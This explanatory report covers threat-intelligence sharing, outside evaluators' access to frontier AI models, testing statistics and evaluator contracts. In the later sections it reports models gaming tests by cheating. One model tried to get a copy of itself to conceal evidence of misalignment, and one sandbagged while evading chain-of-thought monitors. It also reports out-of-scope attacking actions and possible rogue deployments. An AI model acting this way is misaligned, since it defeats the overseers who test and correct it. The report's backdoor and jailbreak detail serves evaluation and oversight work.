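The alliance's requirements have changed since 2017. SOCRadar, a security company that joined later, describes a weekly minimum and a ban on sharing personal data.

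### Why quotas attract junk

If a quota counts files, the easiest way to meet it is to send many nearly identical ones. Each repackaged copy of the same program has a different hash, so a vendor can share a thousand "new" samples that give its rivals almost no new information. It can also lower its standards and send files that may be harmless, which everyone else then has to sort through.

The alliance awards its five points for novelty only to the first member to report an observable, which discourages plain duplicates and rewards speed. But a second sighting earns none of these points, even though it is useful evidence that the first was right. FS-ISAC's analysts depend on such matches to recognize a campaign.

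Context is harder to fake than a new file, but a lazy member could still attach the same vague label to every address it sends. The scheme Daniel described also gave no points for accuracy, so a member that sent detailed but wrong information would have scored well, at least until someone noticed. Daniel said the alliance would refine its algorithm as it learned what members found most useful.

Some exchanges check what members contribute. AMTSO, the antivirus testing body, runs a shared pool of malware samples called the Real-Time Threat List. According to its *RTTL whitepaper* (2025), AMTSO asks members for at least 200 new malicious samples a day and receives about 18,500 submissions a week. A member that meets the quota every day sends at least 1,400 a week, so at most 13 members could have been meeting it. AMTSO says it verifies about 90% of the samples as malicious and contacts members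 that send low-value ones. It also says about 30% of new threats on the list appear there before anywhere else.

The US government also grades submissions to its automated feed. According to CISA's *AIS FAQs*, the agency now attaches an opinion value, rather than a confidence score, to the indicators participants send. This may help recipients choose which warnings to act on, but it does little about free-riding because senders face no penalty for a poor grade.

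Some of the most useful information members share doesn't fit any scoring formula. When the WannaCry ransomware spread in 2017, defenders spent the first few days looking for the phishing emails they assumed had delivered it. The alliance brought its members' analysts together, and they quickly worked out that none of them was seeing any such emails. Reporting that they had looked and found none would probably have earned members no points under the scheme.

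### When one side holds nearly all the data

All these rules depend on members having something to trade, and many don't. The Atlantic Council's *Breaking the Cyber-Sharing Logjam* notes that many organizations in cyber defense consume more information than they supply. The imbalance is extreme between a frontier developer and a small safety vendor, because only the developer has the misuse data.

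In a version of the game where one developer holds all ten reports and nine vendors hold none, sharing all ten would lower the developer's payoff by 30 and raise each vendor's by 10, for a total gain of 90 among the vendors. The developer gets nothing back, so it keeps the reports to itself. The exclusion rule no longer helps, because the developer doesn't need the feed, and expelling the vendors for not contributing would cut off the companies that sharing is meant to help.

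The exchange works if the vendors can give the developer something in return. If each gives something worth 4 to the developer, the developer collects 36 and nets 6. If each vendor gives up 4 to provide it, each also nets 6, the same as when ten equal firms all share. The developer can enforce this by cutting off any vendor that doesn't reciprocate.

But the vendors can't do much to the developer. Any price between 3.33 and 10 per vendor leaves both sides better off, and a developer that is the only source of the data can push the price towards 10. It can also choose its partners. Facebook's *ThreatExchange FAQ* describes a platform where publishers decide who sees their information and how it may be used. This control protects sensitive data, but an AI developer could also use it to share with friendly vendors and leave out its critics.

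### What a small vendor can give instead

A vendor without data can still offer work that the developer would find slow or expensive to do itself. If a biosecurity group already employs the right experts, it may be able to do for 2 what would cost the developer 4. In *How Threat Sharing Hones Your Competitive Edge*, Daniel (2025) recommends this kind of specialization to security companies, advising them to share whatever they can produce more effectively than their peers. The alliance now shares ten types of intelligence, from technical indicators to targeted warnings and best practices.

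For AI, a vendor's payment could take several forms, and the developer would need a way to judge each of them:

| What the vendor gives | Use to the developer | How to check its quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests | Shows what a model can do, or where its safeguards fail | The developer repeats some of them |
| Labels | Tells it which flagged prompts are truly dangerous, so that it can train a better classifier | The developer mixes in prompts whose answers it already knows |
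| Detection tools | Catches a type of misuse that its own systems miss | The developer runs the tool on records the vendor has not seen, including harmless ones |
| Findings | Reveals a new jailbreak or method of misuse | The developer checks whether it works and whether it was already known |

Suppose a developer's classifier flags 1,000 conversations about viruses. Most come from students and laboratory workers, but the developer has too few biologists to identify the rest. It removes the users' details and sends the conversations to the biosecurity group, which labels them. The developer gets a better classifier that blocks fewer legitimate users, and the group learns how people try to misuse models. Members of Microsoft's MAPP likewise do work in exchange for early warnings.

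A vendor that works with several developers can also see things that none of them can. If the same jailbreak works on three companies' models, the vendor may be the first to know, but its contracts may forbid it to tell them.

Daily or weekly minimums work badly when a vendor contributes findings in return for data. A red team might find nothing for four months and then find a universal jailbreak, which is worth more than a steady supply of minor ones. A developer could judge the vendor's work over a year instead, but then the vendor could take data for months before anyone noticed that it was giving little back. The developer also decides what the work is worth, and an evaluator that depends on the developer's data has a reason not to annoy the developer.

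### Fees, subsidies and exclusion

Excluding free-riders is easy to enforce and needs no outside money. But it withholds information that would take almost no effort to share, and it leaves the excluded firm's customers less protected. Exclusion makes sense when the threat of it brings in more reports than exclusion withholds, which is more likely with large security vendors than with a town's IT department. AMTSO makes this distinction by letting national computer emergency response teams and other non-members contribute to its list for free. These teams send 225 to 800 samples a week, fewer than the 1,400 required of a single member.

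Fees pay for staff and software, but they don't produce reports, so a member can pay its dues and still contribute nothing. The Cyber Threat Alliance has both fees and a points minimum for contributions. Its fees depend on a company's revenue, and a cheaper membership doesn't include the right to sit on its board, according to a membership page quoted in the forum thread *How threat intelligence is shared between vendors*. Smaller firms therefore pay less, but the points minimum, as Daniel described it in 2017, was the same for every member.

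Fees risk driving out small members. When MS-ISAC began charging, the Center for Internet Security (CIS), which runs it, reviewed the effect on its threat intelligence. CIS's *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI* found the effect "minimal overall and in some aspects actually positive". CIS has an interest in reassuring paying members, and good intelligence doesn't help the towns that can no longer afford it.

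A sharing group can raise money from sponsors instead of withholding warnings from those who don't pay. Shadowserver (2026), a non-profit that scans the internet for infected and vulnerable machines, gives network owners free reports and encourages partners to fund it by offering them extra benefits, including a say in what it scans first.

A subsidy can also get a new group past its critical mass. In the ten-firm game, a sponsor that covered 2 of the 3 points a firm loses by sharing would lower the threshold from four other contributors to two. The sponsor could stop paying once enough firms had joined, because the exclusion rule would then keep them in the group.

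Gordon and colleagues designed a more exact remedy, in which a sharing center charges each member for the breaches the other members suffer. It also pays each member a fixed subsidy equal to the losses the others would expect if everyone shared fully and spent the right amount on security. A member that withholds a useful warning then pays for the damage to others, and if everyone behaves well, the charges and subsidies are expected to cancel out. However, the center would have to know how likely each member was to suffer a breach and how much it would lose, and companies are reluctant to reveal even that a breach has happened. In a 2002 survey the paper cites, about 48% of respondents said their company told nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it told an ISAC.

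Money is less likely to persuade a frontier developer, because the amounts a sharing center could offer are tiny next to the developer's revenue. Subsidies would help vendors more. For example, a government or foundation could pay a biosecurity group to label flagged prompts, giving the group something to trade for the data it needs.

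## Giving outside evaluators access to models

Outside evaluators can test a model well only if its developer gives them good access. Someone who can send a model questions for five days will learn much less than someone who can examine its internals for a month and read the developer's own test results. The developer decides how much access to give, and most evaluators get something closer to the five days of questions.

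### What an evaluator can receive

Charnock and colleagues divide access into the model itself, information about it, and time.

With black-box access, an evaluator sends prompts and reads the model's responses. As part of this access, the developer may also supply a helpful-only version, let the evaluator switch off the safety classifiers, or show the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before answering. These extras help the evaluator interpret poor answers. If a model gives a poor answer to a question about growing a virus, a tester who has only the public version can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or is withholding it.

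Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, such as token probabilities. The evaluator can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on data the evaluator chooses. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompting doesn't. Some developers let customers fine-tune models, so fine-tuning also shows what those customers could do.

With white-box access, the evaluator can see and change everything, including activations (the numbers a network computes as it handles a prompt) and gradients (which show how the output would change if an input or internal value changed). The evaluator can also examine the safety classifiers separately from the model.

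Documents also help evaluators. The system prompt, a developer's standing instructions to a model, may explain a refusal that a tester would otherwise attribute to the model's training. A list of known weaknesses saves testers from finding them again. The easiest disclosure for a developer is a yes-or-no statement, as when OpenAI told METR in 2025 that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own results. This reveals no secrets, but the evaluator has to take it on trust.

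### Three levels, and the EU's word "appropriate"

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access to models. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models.

The code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary, whether through best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. It doesn't say which kinds of access belong under which term. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels (AL1 to AL3) to fill the gap:

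| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Black-box access, with reasoning, helpful-only versions and classifiers that can be switched off | Token probabilities, fine-tuning, control over how the model picks its words, classifier responses | Activations, gradients, direct access to the classifiers |
| Training data | Which risky topics it includes or leaves out | Nothing more | Detailed contents and how staff filtered them |
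| Developer's own tests | Brief statements about the results | Description of the methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Safeguards | What they are, how they work and how accurate they are | Nothing more | Exact thresholds and the data used to train them |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Term in the EU code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |
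| Suited to | Minor updates and low-risk models | Big jumps in ability | Models whose release depends on the result |

Charnock and colleagues think developers can already provide AL2. They found no case of outside evaluators getting white-box access to a closed model, meaning one whose developer doesn't release its weights (the learned numbers that make it work).

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the mapping is one interpretation, and parts of it can be challenged. They reserve activations and gradients for AL3, but the code includes both in its list of what evaluation teams should have where appropriate. A regulator could therefore ask for white-box access to an ordinary release without treating the request as innovative.

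The code is more specific about time. It gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most risks and methods, so all three levels use that as their minimum. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 got one week in 2025, and two evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 got less. Those evaluations did not meet the minimum for even the lowest level.

The code also lets developers skip outside evaluation if a new model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe. They can also skip it if they search early for a qualified evaluator and fail to find one, for example after a public call open for 20 business days. Few organizations can do this work, so the second exception could apply often.

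Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models, including by demanding access to them, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### How many trials it takes to find a rare failure

Time matters partly because rare failures take many trials to find. Suppose a model does something dangerous in a fraction *p* of trials, and each trial is independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so a tester needs about 3/*p* trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

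If a tester runs 300 trials and sees no failures, the true failure rate is probably below 1%. To rule out a failure that happens once in 10,000 trials, the tester needs about 30,000 trials. At that rate, a model that handles ten million similar requests a day would fail 1,000 times daily.

Imagine that each test takes an hour and the developer lets the evaluator run 50 at once, day and night:

| Time spent running tests | Trials | If none fails, the failure rate is probably below |
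| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 hours | 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 5 days | 6,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 4 weeks (20 business days) | 33,600 | 1 in 11,200 |

Under these assumptions, the code's 20 business days are just enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. If the evaluator spends half that time building and debugging its tests, it can rule out only failure rates above 1 in 5,600. Rate limits, which cap how many requests a user can send, matter just as much. If the evaluator can run only five tests at once instead of 50, 20 business days of testing can rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 1,100.

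Evaluators also have to pay for computing unless the developer does. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the government testing bodies in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to choose a number of trials that balances statistical power against budget. It calls whether cheaper versions of a test are good enough an open question. Developers have given METR free access and tokens, the units in which they bill for model use. This eases the problem but makes METR's sample sizes depend on the companies it tests.

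Long tests give especially few trials. AISI measures hacking ability partly with a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts in April 2026, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. That result is consistent with a true success rate from about 3% to 56%. It proves that the model can complete the attack, which is the more important finding, but gives little information about how often. Had the model failed all ten times, its true success rate could still have been as high as 26%.

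Real failures can be rarer than 1 in 10,000. The Next Web reported three incidents in 141,006 of Anthropic's cybersecurity runs, or about 1 in 47,000. An outsider who ran 300 of the same tests would have had about a 0.6% chance of seeing one. The rate was probably higher among runs where the test systems were wrongly connected to the internet, so 1 in 47,000 is not a fixed property of the models. Still, the case shows why AL3 includes transcripts, since an evaluator with Anthropic's records could have searched all 141,006 runs without paying for new ones.

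Skilled attackers can also find flaws without random trials, by trying something, studying the response and adjusting. The jailbreak that AISI found in GPT-5.5 might never have turned up in 30,000 ordinary prompts. But a failed search is hard to interpret statistically. If experts find nothing in a week, the safeguards may be strong, or a different expert might have found a flaw with one more day.

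### What deeper access finds

Token probabilities can replace many repeated trials. If a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question 60% of the time, a tester needs to sample about 1,000 answers to measure that rate to within three percentage points. If the developer shares token probabilities, the tester can read the 60% directly. Token probabilities help much less when a task takes thousands of steps, or when a model reasons at length before answering, because the reasoning differs from run to run.

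Some flaws are nearly impossible to find without access to a model's internals. For example, a model might have a backdoor that makes it misbehave only when a prompt contains a secret phrase. If the phrase is five words drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10^20 possibilities, too many to try in any testing window. An evaluator with access to gradients can instead calculate which changes to the prompt push the model towards the bad behavior. This is a far better way to search than guessing, though it may still not find the phrase.

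Charnock and colleagues cite experiments by Che and colleagues (2025) on open-weight models, in which access to a model's internal state made red-teaming more effective than prompting alone. Attacks that alter a model's activations or weights can uncover dangerous abilities that prompting misses. White-box methods have also proved the most useful for detecting possible sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test.

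One reasonable objection to relying on these results is that an attacker who can only type prompts into a chat window can't edit activations, so a flaw that appears only after such editing may never matter in practice. This objection is strong when evaluators are testing whether today's safeguards will hold against today's users. It is weaker when they are testing what a model can do, since someone may soon steal the weights or find a better prompt. It doesn't apply to open-weight models, because every user has white-box access.

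We don't know whether the benefits carry over to the largest closed models, since outside evaluators have not had the chance to try. But the alternative, reading the model's reasoning, is becoming less reliable. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there. When researchers instructed it to evade monitors, it could underperform on tests without the monitors noticing. OpenAI concluded that it needs ways to audit alignment besides reading the chain of thought. Recent models also often suspect that they are being tested, and METR (2026) observed a good deal of such reasoning in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

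### What testers got in 2026

METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June 2026, is unusually clear about what a developer handed over. OpenAI gave METR the final version of the model, a "railfree" version, access to the raw chain of thought, a setup guide for outside assessors, and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. The model access was mostly AL1, and it was good AL1 access because METR tested the version that OpenAI was about to release.

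METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, judged by how long it takes a human expert, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it found hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating:

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
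| --- | --- | --- |
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tests can reliably measure |

An evaluator that saw only pass and fail marks would have recorded the last figure, which was about 24 times the first. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of others on software and research tasks, partly because OpenAI had shared other benchmark scores.

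OpenAI also told METR about internal incidents, including some in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment, meaning behavior its developers did not intend. METR was mildly reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported these incidents. But it warned that a later model with fewer visible problems might have learned to hide them, and that checking this would take deep access to the developer's internal systems, beyond what an ordinary pre-release evaluation allows.

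METR did the evaluation under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published text. METR did not say how many days it had for testing, which makes its results harder to interpret, because a short test that finds nothing is much weaker evidence than a long one.

Other testers' reports from 2026 are patchy too:

| Tester | What it examined | Access | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
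| AISI, April | GPT-5.5's cyber ability and safeguards | Pre-release, but no proper test of the final safeguards | Six hours of expert work to find a jailbreak |
| METR, June | GPT-5.6 Sol's ability on software tasks | Final and railfree versions, reasoning, some documents | Not given |
| METR and Redwood Research, after the July breach | Behavior of OpenAI's agents | On OpenAI's premises, mostly one week of records | Six days |

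These times are not directly comparable. AISI's experts took six hours to succeed, but its whole testing period was presumably longer. The visit to OpenAI was to investigate a past event. Neither figure is evidence that 20 business days had become normal by the summer of 2026.

Outside testers also examined GPT-6 Astra before its September release. Futurum's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that AISI found the model still took out-of-scope actions in a minority of cases, including simulated attacks on a software supply chain, even when the task's limits were explicit. Apollo Research found that it falsified data much less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Several testers with different methods gave a more mixed but more useful account than a single internal team, which might have emphasized only one of these findings.

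AISI's trouble with GPT-5.5 also suggests the timing of access matters as much as its length. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change a lot over 20 business days. A developer could offer a long test of an early version and then a few days with the final one. The second test could be short because the tester would already have its attacks ready.

### Theft, leaks and staff time

Besides leaks, developers worry about theft and staff time. Someone with enough white-box access could work out parts of a model, perhaps even its weights, from the numbers it returns. Staff also have to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise visitors in the weeks before a launch, when they are busiest.

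*Third-Party Assessments* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) presents the developers' position that evaluators should get only the minimum information necessary, and only after showing that they can protect it. Requiring evaluators to protect the information is hard to argue with, but the effect of the minimum-information rule depends on who decides what is necessary. Evaluators often can't know whether a document would change their conclusions until they have read it, and developers have an interest in interpreting "necessary" narrowly. *Third-Party Assessments* does accept that testers trying to break safeguards may need a list of known vulnerabilities, and that evaluators checking a developer's results may need a near-identical copy of the model.

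Safeguards can reduce each of these risks, at some cost:

| Safeguard | How it works | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Managed interface | The model stays on the developer's servers, and the evaluator requests particular measurements | The developer decides which requests to allow |
| Secure enclave | Protected hardware runs the evaluator's test on the developer's model, and neither side sees the other's secrets | Slow for very large computations, and everyone has to be online at once |
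| On-site room | The evaluator reads documents or runs tests on the developer's premises | Travel, supervision and short visits |
| Logs and temporary accounts | The developer records who did what, and access ends on a set date | They help to trace a leak but can't undo it |

A managed interface could offer much of the benefit of white-box access without releasing the weights, while the developer logs every request. Suppose an evaluator thinks that a model recognizes tests and behaves better during them. The evaluator sends 500 test prompts and 500 ordinary ones through the interface, requests the activations from one layer, and looks for a pattern that separates the two sets. If there is one, the evaluator can use the interface to suppress it and run the safety tests again.

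The interface's protections can also spoil the evaluation. Developers usually stop people from reconstructing a model by limiting how much output they can collect, and the EU code lists output rate limiting among its measures against theft of model weights. But a low limit also prevents the evaluator from running 30,000 trials. The developer could instead limit the type of output, for example by returning only a pass or fail mark for each trial. The evaluator would then learn very little about the weights, however many trials it ran, but it would have to trust the marking. After METR's experience with cheating, few evaluators would accept pass marks alone, so they would need to read at least a sample of the transcripts.

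Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret. If a developer sees the questions, it can train on them, deliberately or by accident, and later scores will be too high. Under the EU code, developers can't store or analyze an evaluator's test prompts and the model's answers without express permission. That rule conflicts with monitoring for evaluators who misuse a helpful-only model. One solution is for the developer to log who connected, when, and how much they used, while an enclave or a third party keeps the prompts and answers and releases them only if there is reason for suspicion.

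Secure enclaves would be the best solution because they protect both the developer and the evaluator, but Charnock and colleagues think they need to become more efficient and easier to operate before anyone can rely on them at scale. Developers can already take ordinary measures, such as giving an evaluator the least access its task requires, barring wireless devices from review rooms and appointing one person to handle all the evaluator's requests. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, which could save both sides from negotiating the basics every time.

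Staff time is probably the easiest of the three worries to exaggerate. Setting up the first evaluation takes a lot of it, but a developer can reuse the same interface, agreement and staff for the next one. Delay is a more serious problem. A company that holds a finished model for four weeks while competitors release theirs may lose customers, and an enclave would not prevent that. Letting evaluators start on early versions would shorten the delay, and a rule that applied to every developer would reduce the competitive disadvantage.

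### Government testers

Government testers have some advantages over private ones. They may know classified details about weapons or cyberattacks, so they can judge whether a model's answer would help an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that outside testing is especially useful in such areas. Developers have also trusted government testers with sensitive material. OpenAI and Anthropic gave AISI and CAISI several versions of their safety classifiers, the scores the classifiers assigned, and details of how the safeguards worked and their known vulnerabilities. Charnock and colleagues use these cases as evidence that AL2 access is already the state of the art.

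AISI's cyber tests include 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty. On the expert-level tasks, Digital Watch reported average pass rates of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Claude Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. The gap between the first two would be fewer than three tasks even if all 95 were expert-level, so it is weak evidence about which model was better. The gap between the top two and the bottom two is much stronger evidence. AISI ran the same tests on models from rival companies, so it could make a comparison that neither company could make alone before release.

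In the United States, a June 2, 2026 executive order called for a framework to test whether advanced American models could carry out cyberattacks. The White House completed the framework by the August deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officials are to assess models before their wider release, but companies can decline. The tests cover only hacking, so a model with dangerous biological capabilities could pass them.

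Within weeks, the American scheme conflicted with British testing. On September 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior official said that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. It was the second time that month that AISI had missed out on a new Anthropic model. The administration dropped the request in October.

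The American position has some merit because an extra tester adds to the risk of a leak, and a government may reasonably want to know what a domestic company has built before foreign officials do. But AISI's work on GPT-5.5 showed what an extra tester can contribute. Putting one government first also uses up time that is already short. If US testers take 20 business days and British testers then take the same, the developer has to wait eight weeks or leave the second group out. Testing at the same time would avoid that choice, and the two governments could divide the work.

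Countries can already cooperate on testing through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The network works on shared testing methods, which would make it easier for one government to rely on another's results. But testers also need access to models. AISI depends on developers' goodwill for that access, and in September it also depended on the US government's.

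## Contract terms, payment and the independence of evaluators

An evaluator with good access to a model may still be unable to publish what it finds. Before testing starts, the developer and the evaluator usually sign a contract that covers secrecy, publication, payment and rights to the results. The public rarely sees these contracts. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that developers can heavily influence when a test happens, what it covers and whether the results are published.

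### Who picks the evaluator

The developer nearly always pays for outside testing. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers as engaging outsiders "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", so the developer also judges when a test is worthwhile.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, includes a survey in which companies named their testers and described their terms:

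| Developer | Outside testers it named | Who controls publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | AISI, CAISI, Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio, Gray Swan, FAR.AI | Evaluators need approval to publish pre-release results, and OpenAI has the final say over its own system cards |
| Anthropic | AISI, with a pointer to its system cards for the rest | Evaluators may publish after Anthropic's review and possible redaction, and Anthropic also writes its own summary |
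| Google DeepMind | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Google DeepMind publishes its own summary and has the final say |
| Meta | Scale AI, Handshake AI, Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio and three others | No answer |

The survey asked for testers with no financial or governance ties to the developer. Meta's list includes Scale AI, a data company in which Meta bought a 49% stake in 2025. OpenAI was more careful, listing AISI, CAISI and METR as having no financial ties to it, but Irregular, Apollo Research and SecureBio only as having no governance ties. Those three tested GPT-5.5 for hacking, scheming and biological risks, so OpenAI probably funds much of the private testing that its system cards cite. Readers of a system card should know about such funding, though it doesn't show that the results were wrong.

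Z.ai, a Chinese developer, said it had commissioned no outside testing. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), xAI said outsiders had tested its model but did not name them, so nobody could check whether they were independent.

Apollo Research appears on three of the four lists. An evaluator with several clients can survive losing one, but if it gets a reputation for being difficult, it may lose the others too.

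### What OpenAI's contracts say

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its agreements with testers. The excerpts are illustrative and individual contracts may differ, but OpenAI has published more of its terms than other developers have.

The evaluator must keep secret what it learns about OpenAI, the work it produces for OpenAI, and the terms of the agreement. It can use this information only for its work for OpenAI. For example, if a tester discovered a new type of jailbreak on an unreleased OpenAI model, it couldn't try the method on Google's models or warn Google without OpenAI's permission.

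The evaluator can publish non-commercial research based on its work, but only after OpenAI approves the text in writing. Outputs from unreleased models are confidential, and the contract treats each version of a model separately. Testers often receive early versions, so if an evaluator saw dangerous behavior in a version that OpenAI never released, the evaluator would need permission to describe it even after the final model came out. In one of the excerpts, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then the model is usually obsolete.

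OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. METR's experience supports this, as it said that OpenAI's review of its GPT-5 report had not changed the report's conclusions, takeaways or tone. But the published contract excerpts don't limit OpenAI to those two grounds for refusing approval, so evaluators rely on the company not to refuse on others.

Developers need some right of review, because a report could reveal trade secrets or a working attack. A contract could limit the developer to removing listed kinds of information within a fixed number of days, and let the evaluator say whether the removals affected its conclusions. METR has already had a similar arrangement with Anthropic, which showed METR an unredacted report on sabotage risks so that METR could judge what the public version left out.

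### Who owns the tests

Under OpenAI's terms, the evaluator can use its work for research and education but not commercially. It either keeps this right or gets it back from OpenAI as a license. A non-profit loses little, unlike a commercial firm that makes its living from its tests. Under the agreement, nothing the firm already had counts as confidential, so a firm is better off bringing finished tests than writing new ones under the contract.

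Test questions also lose their value if the developer can train on them. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it doesn't log what outside evaluators type or what the model answers. OpenAI said it would delete such records on request when technically possible, though it sometimes isn't before a release.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) says an agreement with evaluators who work on the developer's premises may include rules for storing, deleting or reviewing their notes, but warns that too much control by the developer could undermine the assessment. Notes might reveal trade secrets, but an evaluator who can't take any away has to write the report partly from memory. The agreement could instead have a third party hold the notes in escrow, so that neither side could quietly alter or destroy them.

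### Whether a bad finding can reach a regulator

OpenAI's published terms allow an evaluator to disclose what a law or court order requires, but the evaluator must try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. The excerpts contain no clause that lets an evaluator go to a regulator on its own initiative. If an evaluator found something alarming in an unreleased model and no law required a report, it would have to persuade OpenAI to act or risk breaching the contract.

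OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it has no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body when a model exceeds the company's own threshold for unacceptable risk. Google DeepMind's safety framework says the company aims to tell governments about an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, but the commitment is weaker because the company decides when a risk meets that standard.

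Government testers avoid part of the problem, since their governments already have whatever AISI or CAISI finds. But neither is a regulator, and OpenAI says both sometimes prefer to keep their findings private. For private evaluators, the simplest remedy is a contract clause naming the authorities they can contact without the developer's permission. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors give their full, unredacted reports to a company's board and, in some cases, to regulators.

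### METR's better terms, and their limits

METR negotiated unusually good terms for a pilot study of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use inside their companies. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and shared non-public information about how they monitored the agents. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public one about all four. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it hard to shut down.

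According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), no company had the right to approve the public report. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made only minor edits in response.

METR allowed each company to withdraw silently at any time before the company approved the use of its information. If six companies had joined and two had left after reading unflattering private reports, readers would have seen the same four names and not known that any company had left. METR's confidentiality policy makes such a withdrawal even harder to notice, because only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename (METR, 2026).

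The companies could also redact non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing information was highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR says its need for good relationships with the companies affected its choices. It deserves credit for admitting this, but it also shows how a company can influence a report without any right to veto it.

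Medicine deals with trials that are quietly dropped by having researchers register them before they know the results. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* suggests that AI evaluation needs something similar, mainly so that people can compare results. A public list of evaluations that had begun would also show which ones were later dropped.

### What AEF-1 requires

The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of independent evaluation organizations. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, an invitation to the launch event, promised a new standard for independent evaluations. This became AEF-1, whose first version dates from December 2025 and whose full title is *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, set out its conditions, and the companies' survey answers give a rough idea of how far current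 practice meets them:

| Condition | What AEF-1 asks for | Current practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access | At least open-ended queries, and ideally the model's internals | OpenAI and Meta gave some testers helpful-only or base models; Google DeepMind turned off some safety filters |
| Resources | Enough computing for repeated and exploratory tests | OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta set limits above those for ordinary customers |
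| Time | Enough for a thorough assessment | The longest continuous access that two companies reported was between two and three weeks |
| Analytic autonomy | Control over the scope, the methods and how to present the results | OpenAI must approve publication of pre-release results; Google DeepMind writes its own summary |
| Methodological transparency | An open account of how the evaluator reached its results | Varies by evaluator |

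Current practice falls furthest short of the standard on evaluators' freedom to interpret their own results. According to the Future of Life Institute, for an earlier model Google DeepMind collected the evaluators' raw data and analyses, and its own experts then rated the severity of the harms and wrote the reports. The outsiders in effect supplied evidence for an internal assessment. This can improve the company's decisions, but it is a weak form of independent evaluation.

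AEF-1 applies to one evaluation at a time, so an evaluator could meet every condition for one model, publish a harsh report and get no access to the next. Adan and colleagues argue that an independent evaluator must also be able to continue its work across model releases without risking its access. They examined 12 African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who designed the tests but did not control the computing, funding or model access were at most partly independent. These were small projects in places with few resources, but a well-funded evaluator in London also relies on the developer for access to the model.

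### The four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to say how much their conclusions depend on trusting the company. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor can claim | Feasible now? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Mostly information from the company | Something about a particular system | Yes, this is the best of current practice |
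| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less of the company's word | Something about risks across the company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions than AAL-2, across the company's systems, processes and risks | The same, with greater confidence | No |
| AAL-4 | As little as possible on trust | The company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | No |

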